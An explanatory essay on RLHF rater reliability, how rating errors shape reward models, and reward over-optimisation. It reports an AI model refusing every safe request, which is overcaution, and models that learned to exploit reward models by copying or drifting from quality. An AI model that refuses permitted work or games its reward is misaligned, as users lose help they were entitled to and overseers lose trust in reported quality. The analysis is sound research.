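Developers commonly check their preparation by measuring how often people choose the same answer. The published figures measure quite different things.

| Project | Whose agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters who supplied training labels, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters who supplied no training labels, with each other | 77.3% |
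| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic's researchers with the raters | about 63% |
| Sparrow | Raters judging whether Sparrow broke a rule | "do not always agree" |
| HelpSteer3 | The three raters of each pair who agreed most, after NVIDIA dropped the most disputed pairs | weighted κ of 0.890 |

Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so 72.6% is less impressive than it looks. If each rater independently picks the right answer with probability p, two raters agree with probability

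p² + (1 − p)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. An agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and 77.3% to about 87%. The 63% at Anthropic depends on how reliable the researchers were. If they were always right, the raters' accuracy was also 63%. If both groups made mistakes equally often, it was about 75%. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but they based it on only about 320 examples and suspected that these were unusually difficult.

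Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on rating summaries in which researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Better-trained raters can't be expected to agree much more often than that on similar tasks unless the researchers first settle their own differences.

Oddly, OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed more often than its screened ones. This shows that a team can reach a high agreement rate without screening, but not that screening made raters worse, because the two groups may have judged different answers.

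NVIDIA's figure of 0.890 is not a percentage. Its raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Weighted κ, or kappa, compares the gaps between their scores with the gaps that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Squaring the gaps between verdicts gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones.

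NVIDIA collected three to five ratings per pair and kept the three closest to each other. If five raters gave −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, NVIDIA would keep 2, 2 and 3, average them and round the result to 2, a clear preference for the second answer. If the other two raters had marked that answer down because it scolded the user, the final score would not reflect their objection. NVIDIA also discarded pairs on which even the three closest ratings differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the high κ, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

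Agreement between raters can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose raters independently choose correctly 80% of the time, and therefore agree on 68% of pairs. Now suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a scolding answer that 90% of raters wrongly prefer. Raters agree on 82% of those pairs, which raises overall agreement to 69.4%, but their overall accuracy falls to 73%. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the ratings had improved. Comparing the raters' labels with labels from the developer's own staff would expose the problem, unless the staff make the same mistake.

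*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to have the same people provide the training ratings and evaluate the finished model, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they rate.

### Working conditions

Hurried or confused raters can't make full use of good instructions. Some figures on American workers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a non-profit. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July that year. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results, so the percentages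 shouldn't be applied to all raters.

According to the study's summary, 87% of respondents are regularly given tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure appears to count everyone who didn't answer "never". It includes the 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. More informatively, 46% said this happened several times a week or more. Only 15% called their training highly effective, and 36% called it ineffective.

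Training was also unpaid for 26% of all respondents and 56% of independent contractors. More than half were not paid for taking qualification tests. These workers lose money when they study the instructions carefully, as did the scriptwriter in the previous section who turned off his time tracker to read them.

About 69% of respondents had to keep to an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Another worker, who had to check videos for rule violations, said he would be paid for only five minutes even if the video lasted three hours. Time limits have also tightened in some newer, better-paid work, including the retail specialist's.

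Workers often didn't know how their employers judged them. Only 14% said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. Some had work rejected without an explanation, so they couldn't tell how to improve. One worker at the vendor GlobalLogic described getting almost no training and being required to reach 97% accuracy, with reference documents that didn't cover many of the AI answers to be rated. If those judgments were as subjective as the ones on which researchers agree 73% of the time, workers could reach 97% only by guessing what the checker wanted.

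Nineteen of OpenAI's roughly 40 raters for InstructGPT answered a voluntary survey. Most said they enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the researchers' communication, though some found the tasks repetitive. DeepMind paid its raters at least a local living wage, monitored their well-being and let them skip upsetting tasks without penalty. But these were research projects whose teams chose to publish their methods, and conditions under commercial contracts may be worse.

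AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed workers about their conditions and didn't test the quality of their ratings. The survey makes it plausible that rushed raters make more mistakes, but it provides no evidence that those mistakes favour scolding over kindness.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Time pressure also gives raters a reason to use a chatbot to do their ratings. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA encouraged raters to check facts with a search engine but banned language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Raters also had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, which gives vendors text to inspect for signs of a chatbot.

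Raters may use chatbots even when this is banned. When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the developer pays for a human judgment but unknowingly receives AI feedback, and the chatbot's preferences enter the data. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their agreement rate may also rise, even though they are contributing less of their own judgment.

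### When a rating is wrong

So far, a rating has counted as wrong if it differs from what the developer wants. That is true under only one of Coyne's three accounts of a rater's job. He argues that developers should decide what they are asking for before they choose raters or check their work.

On the extension account, raters stand in for the developer, so preferring answer B is a mistake whenever the developer would have chosen A.

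On the evidence account, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether reheating makes the rice safe, and a rater who gets it wrong has made an ordinary error. It may also be what people in general think, such as whether most of them would find answer B offensive. If most would, a rater who honestly likes answer B is accurate evidence of a minority view, and the error would be to treat her as typical.

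On the authority account, raters help decide how the model should behave, much as legislators help decide the law. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority. A random or representative group might, if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. The developer could then object that a rater had misread the question or that the group was unrepresentative, but it couldn't object merely that the group had chosen the wrong tone.

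| Account | Suitable raters | Example of a question | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Comparison with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | How well the raters reflect the public; they needn't agree |
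| Authority | A random or representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Whether the procedure was fair; raters needn't agree |

OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with researchers, which fits the extension account. Anthropic's approach is harder to classify. It let raters decide what "helpful" means, which makes sense if their views are evidence or carry authority, but 20 prolific Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of the public. Disagreement with Anthropic's researchers indicates poor quality only if the raters were supposed to think like them.

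NVIDIA's practice of discarding outlying ratings is easier to defend for computer code, where an outlying rating is probably a mistake, than for tone. If two out of five raters find an answer condescending, the developer may want to know that 40% of users could react the same way.

Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing the right account of the rater's role for each. For the question about rice, a food-safety expert could judge the advice, and a broad group of users could judge how it felt to receive it. This would also make the complaint about badly trained raters more precise, since raters can misapply a company's policy on scolding but can't be wrong about whether a scolding offends them.

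### Raters without a settled view

All three accounts assume that raters hold some view for developers to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do, citing decades of survey research. In a 1964 study by Philip Converse, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. People also form preferences on the spot, and the wording of a question or the order of its options can change which preference they form.

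Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent each person's ratings were in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and then removed the most inconsistent raters. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The shift suggests that the inconsistent raters' ratings leaned in a particular direction, because removing purely random noise should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

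The flips don't show which verdicts were right. Removing inconsistent raters also changes who is left, and the remaining raters may hold different values from those removed, as well as steadier ones. Judging harm on a scale is also more abstract than choosing between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that some inconsistency is informative, since a person who prefers answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for it.

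One proposal is for developers to repeat some questions on another day, reword them, or swap the order of the answers, and give less weight to raters whose choices change for no good reason. These tests would catch a rater who clicks at random, but not one who consistently misunderstands "helpful" or prefers answers that scold.

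## How rating errors pass into the model

Raters who click at random produce wrong labels that weaken the preference other raters express. When raters share an error, such as favoring responses that scold, their labels can reverse that preference, and training then reinforces the reversed preference as it would any other.

### Random error

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to the question about rice, the calm one, to answer B, which scolds. Now suppose that tired or distracted raters click the wrong button on a share e of the labels, whichever answer they prefer. If p is the share who prefer A, then A wins in

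p + e(1 − 2p)

of the labels. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, that is 68%. The score gap between the answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still comes out ahead. It does so at any flip rate below 50%, the point at which the labels carry no information.

Collecting more labels compensates for random error, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. A flip rate of e multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Compared with error-free rating, a flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels, a rate of 30% about 6 times, and a rate of 40% 25 times. Real flip rates also vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) notes, for example, that longer answers demand more of raters and may lead to more mistakes.

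Some habits that raters share also have the same effect as random error. Suppose raters would choose answer A 80% of the time, but a fifth of them always pick the answer on the left. If the software shuffles the answers' positions, those raters pick A half the time, and A's share of the labels falls to 74%, the same as if 10% of the labels had been flipped. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this equivalence for mistakes that favour one side. Shuffling doesn't correct a shared preference for scolding answers, because raters favour the scolding answer whichever side it appears on.

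### Shared error

Suppose that 40% of raters think a scolding teaches people to be careful and choose answer B 90% of the time, while the rest choose it only 30% of the time. B then wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the labels, which gives it a lead of 0.16 in the reward model's scores even though most raters usually reject it. Random flips could hardly have this effect, because if every rater would choose B 30% of the time without errors, 60% of their labels would have to flip for B to reach 54%.

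Collecting more labels from this pool would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. A single rater picks B 54% of the time, while a majority of three picks it 56% of the time, a majority of 101 picks it 79%, and a majority of 1,001 picks it 99%.

Two raters from this pool agree on the pair about 50% of the time, so a developer who looks only at the agreement rate could easily mistake the two camps for raters who are guessing, even though raters in the camp that likes scolding agree with one another 82% of the time. The developer can look for such camps only if each label is recorded with the rater who gave it.

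### How training enlarges a small majority

Suppose the starting model scolds in 10% of its answers, so the odds of scolding are 1 to 9. If scolding answers score 0.16 higher and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies those odds by e^(0.16/0.05), or about 24.5. The odds become 2.7 to 1, and the model scolds in about 73% of its answers.

| Raters | Labels for scolding | Score gap for scolding | Scolding after training |
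|---|---|---|---|
| All choose it 30% of the time | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.001% |
| The same raters, with 20% random flips | 38% | −0.49 | under 0.001% |
| 40% choose it 90% of the time, the rest 30% | 54% | 0.16 | 73% |

Random flips in the ratings cut the gap by almost half but make no practical difference to the finished model. The error that raters share makes the model usually behave in a way that training would otherwise have removed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process formally for flattery.

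These figures assume that the model has only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real models choose among countless answers. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* tested training in a case where the optimum could be calculated. After two million sampled texts, the model was still significantly short of the optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap.

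The result also depends heavily on β and on the starting rate. With β = 0.1, scolding would end at 36% instead of 73%. If the starting model scolded in 1% of its answers and β stayed at 0.05, the rate would end at 20%. OpenAI's researchers used a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for summaries of news articles, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1, so 0.05 is not extreme.

### Raters who rewarded copying

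Those summaries are a real example of raters sharing a preference that the researchers didn't want. Raters chose the best of four summaries. They were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions didn't mention copying. Before training, the model opened its summary with the article's first three words for 10.4% of news articles. After training on 60,000 labels, it did so for 77.6%. It had learned to copy whole sentences from the article almost all the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles.

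The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model. If so, the raters followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete. This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some raters just checked for copying, which is much faster than checking facts.

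According to the paper's table of agreement rates for the Reddit summaries, raters chose the same summary as each other 46% of the time and the same summary as a researcher 38% of the time. Raters who share an error would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and raters.

### Experiments with wrong labels

To measure the effect of rating errors, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually replace the raters with a large model and treat its scores as correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Their "gold" judge was T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on human preferences. A smaller model, T5-Large, wrote summaries of Reddit posts and replies to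 requests for help. The researchers added errors to the judge's labels, tuned the smaller model on them with DPO, and counted how often the judge scored the tuned model's outputs above the untuned model's.

Three kinds of simulated rating error did about the same harm at the same error rate: flipping labels at a fixed rate, making mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality, and adding noise to the judge's scores before comparing them. Another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The tuned model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

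Random flips do little damage until the flip rate is high, probably because training depends mainly on which answer has the higher score, and that becomes hard to detect only as the flip rate approaches 50%. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong, which would put many datasets in or near the range where noise does little damage. But none of their simulated raters leaned towards longer, ruder or more flattering answers. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the errors could be nearly harmless if they are random, but much more harmful if they all favour scolding.

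Newer experiments support the finding about random error but also complicate it. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. For a small reward model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger one, it halved at 33%. The flip formula predicts that the gap will halve at about 22% for a pair on which raters split 80 to 20.

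Developers could easily miss this damage. They commonly check a reward model by measuring how often it scores the chosen answer higher, and in Wu's smaller model this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on 50% wrong labels picked answers no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them still rose as the number of answers grew. A developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

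The reward model favoured longer answers more strongly when its labels were random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. With no usable information about quality in the labels, the model relied on length, which is easy to detect. Random error can therefore allow a bias that no rater wanted, although Wu found a bias towards length and didn't measure rudeness.

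Which pairs are mislabeled can matter more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on pairs with the largest score gaps, the reward model stayed mostly intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps made it nearly useless. This seems to conflict with Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found no extra harm from errors concentrated on close pairs. The difference may be that their method mislabeled only some close pairs, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which consistently trained the reward model to get small differences backwards. Answers A and B differ only in tone, so they could be a close pair for a rater who cares mainly about accuracy.

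Other tests of random error gave similar results. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it tested got worse as the share of flipped labels in safety data rose to 30%, and that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark with 25% random noise, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532, near chance, when trained on entirely random labels. A systematic shift in how raters used the rating scale made little difference. Some habits shared by raters are evidently harmless, and these may include the stronger verdicts that one vendor's raters gave for HelpSteer3.

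In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that consistently favoured shorter answers, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Dr.DPO, a method designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the flips towards shorter answers reached 20%. The researchers' own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference collapses under a small change to the model, declined more gradually. A preference for short answers could make a model curt, but the researchers measured how accurately the model ranked answers, not how it sounded to users.

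### Cleaning up the labels

Developers can try to remove errors before training. Gao, Alon and Metzler discarded pairs on which the gold judge saw little difference between the answers. This improved the tuned model when errors were more common on close pairs, even when the filter discarded over half of the data. The filter didn't help against uniform random flips, because clear pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. A stronger KL penalty didn't help either, and sometimes made the model worse. The filter also relied on the gold judge to identify the close pairs, and a developer with such a judge would have little need for raters.

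*RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to correct rating errors. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. Models tuned on the altered labels improved more than models tuned on the originals, so the procedure apparently fixed more mistakes than it introduced.

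The procedure works because the reward model learns the majority's preference, so isolated labels that contradict it can be detected. For the same reason, the procedure would make a shared error worse. In the pool where 54% of labels favour scolding, the reward model scores scolding higher, so the procedure would reverse the 46% of labels that chose the calm answer.

Asking raters to explain their choices is an unreliable way to catch rating errors. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI answers and justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that a label records what the rater thought. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because Wu swapped the answers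 after people had chosen.

### Over-optimisation

Training can go wrong even when every label is right. A reward model only estimates what raters want, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to give answers that score well without being good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters, and its labels always favoured the answer it scored higher. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels and then optimised language models against them. Scores from the new reward models kept rising, while scores from the original reward model rose and then fell.

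They expressed the gain in the gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, they found

R = d(a − b · d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(a − b · log d)

Here a reflects how quickly the model improves at first, and b reflects how much the reward model's faults reduce that improvement. In best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, the score would peak at a distance of 2.5 and fall below its starting level beyond 5. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), so removing the separate reward model doesn't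 avoid the problem.

Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any increase in score that reflects real improvement is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When the errors vary as much as true quality does, half of the apparent gain is real, so true quality still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute falls in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, length may correlate with quality among the answers that raters compare, but stop doing so among much longer answers.

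Something similar could happen with tone. Raters might rightly prefer a direct warning about the rice to a vague one. If the reward model then always scored more direct answers higher, it could push the language model into a bluntness that no rater had seen. A model could become abrasive this way without any rating mistake, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't test for this.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that more data reduces over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, and above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores. The KL penalty was less useful than expected. In the experiments it worked like stopping training early and didn't produce a better model at a given distance from the starting model, though the paper notes that other settings might give a different result.

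Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how data and distance combine. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, letting the model drift further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested how the gain grows with M on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a judge with 70 billion parameters. The pattern held when 33.6% of the labels contradicted the judge's scores, so extra labels do help against random error. They help very slowly, however. On the fitted curve, the gain from going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat.

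Collecting new labels on the tuned model's own answers also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the true score. But a pool of raters who liked scolding would presumably reward it again in every round. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which is how errors shared by the raters do harm.

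### Correct ratings and a reversed reward

The most extreme failure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* came from a code change rather than a rating error. The researchers were training a model to continue stories in a positive, happy tone, and had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The code change then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters disliked most.

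A bug that reverses the reward would normally produce gibberish, but this one also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two mistakes together kept the model's language natural. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the story's opening was. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

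If the sign of the reward is reversed, accurate ratings make the outcome worse. If raters chose the scolding answer 30% of the time, its score gap would normally be −0.85. Reversing the sign makes this 0.85, and with β = 0.05 and the same starting rate of 10%, the model would scold almost every time. Offensive behaviour in a finished model therefore doesn't show that raters approved of it, and an investigator would have to check the labels to find out.

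### Strain as a possible shared error

Working under the same conditions could also lead raters to share an error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress or distressing material may change many raters' preferences in the same direction. They present no rating data to support this hypothesis. Most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain concerns content moderators and safety labellers, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

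In a simple model, strain affects a share f of the labels and raises the chance of preferring a certain type of answer by δ in those labels, so the overall preference for it rises by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, raters who would have split evenly on a pair split 53 to 47 in favour of that type. The score gap is then about 0.12, and with β = 0.05, exact optimisation would multiply the odds of that answer by 11.

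Checks on agreement between raters would not reveal the shift if strain had affected all of them in the same way. Hiring more raters from the same workplace wouldn't remove it, and would also add less information than the headcount suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the judgments of N people in groups of n are worth only

N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

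independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation within each group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 48. They chose the correlation as an illustration, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

The hypothesis gives little support to the claim about scolding models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, because people in distress look for reassurance. The equations could equally well describe a preference for harshness, but the psychological argument supports a preference for warmth.

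A developer could test the idea by checking whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, after allowing for changes in topics, instructions and model versions. Stable preferences would count against the idea. Outsiders can look for the predicted pattern in finished models, such as unusually strong validation in replies to people in distress, but they can't follow individual raters over time because vendors and developers keep the necessary records private.

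## A documented case: unclear labelling instructions and a model that refused everything

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to trace a fault from the labelling instructions to the finished model, but Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did. They warned that imprecise instructions could make a model overcautious or judgmental, and they saw overcaution in their own experiment, where a model trained on raters' labels refused every safe request in the test set.

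### What the raters did

The researchers wanted a chatbot to follow a simplified policy on erotic material, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigned each request one of three kinds of answer. The model should firmly refuse a request for malware, giving only a short apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user talked of harming themselves, it should reply more gently and acknowledge their feelings. It should answer safe requests in full, even when they touched on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a piece of hateful text. Of the 5,871 training prompts, 2,679 called for a full answer, 2,679 for a firm refusal and 513 for a gentle one.

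For each prompt, a rater generated four answers with a model and scored each from 1 to 7. When the model was supposed to refuse, a perfect refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less, and an answer containing forbidden content earned a 1. Raters also supplied an ideal answer, which they could copy from the model or write themselves. The researchers trained the model to imitate the ideal answers and turned the scores into comparisons for the reward model. These comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data. The rest came from raters who had judged helpfulness alone, in conversations without unsafe requests.

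The raters weren't novices. They knew the policy and had spent several months labelling similar prompts under similar instructions, with detailed guidelines on scoring.

### The missing refusals

The instructions told raters to make the scores of the four answers as varied as possible, and to generate new answers if necessary. They didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their four answers. For the question about rice, a rater could follow the instructions fully by collecting a full answer, a thin one, a confused one and a wrong one, and scoring them 7, 5, 3 and 1. None of these answers is a refusal, so the scores contain no information about whether refusing is bad.

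Only a third of the safe prompts had a badly rated refusal. The data had equal numbers of safe prompts and prompts that called for a firm refusal, so the ratings favoured refusing on 2,679 prompts and counted against it on roughly 893. Mu and colleagues report the same three-to-one ratio.

This could happen without any rater misjudging an answer. The raters rarely saw the answer that the reward model needed to learn from, which is different from a shared error, where many raters prefer the wrong answer. More competent raters could have left the same gap, because the instructions didn't require them to fill it.

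### How the scores led to blanket refusal

The researchers found that, on safe prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. Its training data contained plenty of evidence that refusals were good but little about when they were bad.

If training found the best response to each prompt separately, the model would still answer safe questions despite the near-tie, because answers scored slightly higher than refusals. Mu and colleagues say only that the near-tie made the reward easier to exploit. A likely explanation for the blanket refusals is that habits learned on one prompt carry over to others, and "always refuse" is an easy habit to learn. The invented scores below show how always refusing could also earn the most reward overall if half the requests are safe and half are unsafe.

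| Illustrative scores | Faulty reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an unsafe request | 2 | 2 |
| Complying with an unsafe request | −2 | −2 |
| Answering a safe question | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusing a safe question | 0.7 | −2 |
| Average for a model that refuses everything | 1.35 | 0 |
| Average for a model that treats 95% of requests correctly | 1.30 | 1.23 |

The faulty scores heavily penalise a model when it mistakes an unsafe request for a safe one and complies, but give it almost no reward for answering safe questions, so it can avoid the risk by refusing everything.

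Refusals also spread in models that only imitate example answers, without a reward model or preference labels. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that a model trained to refuse toxic prompts also starts refusing harmless prompts that look toxic, early in training, because the two kinds of prompt are close in the model's learning. Some over-refusal is therefore likely in any model that learns to refuse, even if its raters and their instructions are faultless.

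### Why the fault appeared only after training

Reviewers who checked a sample of the labels would have found little to correct, because raters correctly gave high scores to good refusals of unsafe requests and to good answers to safe questions. The agreement rate wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since it measures whether raters score the same answers alike, not whether they have scored the right kinds of answers. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training might not have revealed it either, because those labels would have had the same gap.

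During reinforcement learning, the language model began writing refusals of a kind that was rare in the data raters had collected, and the reward model scored them too highly. A developer who tested only unsafe requests would have missed the fault, because the model refused everything and so had a perfect safety score. The researchers caught it because they also tested safe requests.

The developers could have caught the fault sooner by comparing the reward model's scores for refusals and helpful answers on safe prompts. This check doesn't require a finished language model, so a developer can run it after training the reward model and before starting reinforcement learning. However, a developer has to suspect the fault to know to look for it.

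To fix the problem, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had compiled by hand. They then trained a new reward model and a new language model, which no longer refused everything. They didn't need raters for this, because a stock refusal fits almost any question and is plainly a bad answer to a safe one. Missing examples of condescension would be harder to supply from a stock list, because a convincing scolding usually has to refer to what the user asked.

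### Results after the repair

Mu and colleagues compared the repaired model with two others, one trained on helpfulness data alone and one trained with their remedy, a set of written rules that a model applies. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They considered 283 of the prompts safe to answer and thought 70 required a firm refusal.

| Training data | Safe prompts answered | No disallowed content | Combined score |
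|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus raters' safety labels, repaired | 84.7% | 100% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained on the raters' safety labels scored lower than the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety labels, because it still refused roughly 40 safe prompts, compared with about 5 for the helpfulness-only model and 8 for the model trained with rules. One was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. However, the model trained on the raters' labels was the only one that never produced disallowed content in this test, and a developer who cares mainly about preventing such content might prefer it.

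The researchers' internal automatic tests use the same yes-or-no judgments that they used to train the model with rules, so a fault that the automatic judge misses in training will also go undetected in testing. Two outside checks are more independent. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the model with raters' safety labels answered 95.5% and the other two answered at least 99.5%, as judged by GPT-4. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, checked replies to unsafe requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified as safe 98.8% of replies from the model with raters' labels, 95.2% from the one with rules and 85.7% from the helpfulness-only model. Both checks support the order found by the human judges.

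In a smaller set of models, the one with raters' labels already refused about 11% of safe prompts after imitating the ideal answers, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 25%. The model with rules started at a similar level, 10%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 6%. So the remaining over-refusal came partly from learning to imitate refusals, and the reward model made it considerably worse despite the repair.

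These figures are correct only if the paper's table of detailed results was printed with two column heads swapped, the one for avoiding over-refusal and the one for avoiding unsafe content. With the heads as printed, the helpfulness-only model would be safer than the one trained on safety labels, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The text also reports that adding rules to the raters' reward model cut refusals of safe prompts by 16 percentage points, which matches the table only if the heads are swapped. But the rows for an experiment with outdated safety labels match the text only with the heads as printed, so those rows are less certain.

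### Did the raters make the model judgmental?

Mu and colleagues don't report how often their models were judgmental. The closest figure they give is the share of firm refusals in the ideal style, which rules out judgment, insults and threats, but also harmless additions such as an offer of further information. Among the smaller models, the helpfulness-only one used this style 0% of the time, the one trained with rules 76.7%, and the one trained on the repaired human labels 93.8%.

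The human labels therefore greatly improved how the model refused. Any language that the automatic judge considered judgmental would have disqualified a firm refusal, so at most about 6% of the model's firm refusals can have contained it. The overlap between the automatic test and the rules can't explain the model's lead, because it should have favoured the model trained with rules. One extra sentence was enough to disqualify a refusal, so the helpfulness-only model's 0% doesn't mean that it scolded everyone.

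The only answer in the paper that the researchers label a "Bad Judgy Refusal" also comes from the helpfulness-only model, which had learned nothing from raters about how to refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, it said it did not want to provide such information and offered to help with something that doesn't threaten people's lives. The model trained on raters' safety labels just apologised and said it couldn't help.

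Scores from the reward model trained only on helpfulness labels may help explain why. It scored plain refusals, badly phrased refusals and forbidden content about equally on requests that the language model should refuse. The raters' conversations contained no unsafe requests, so the raters hadn't taught it to reward or penalise judgmental refusals.

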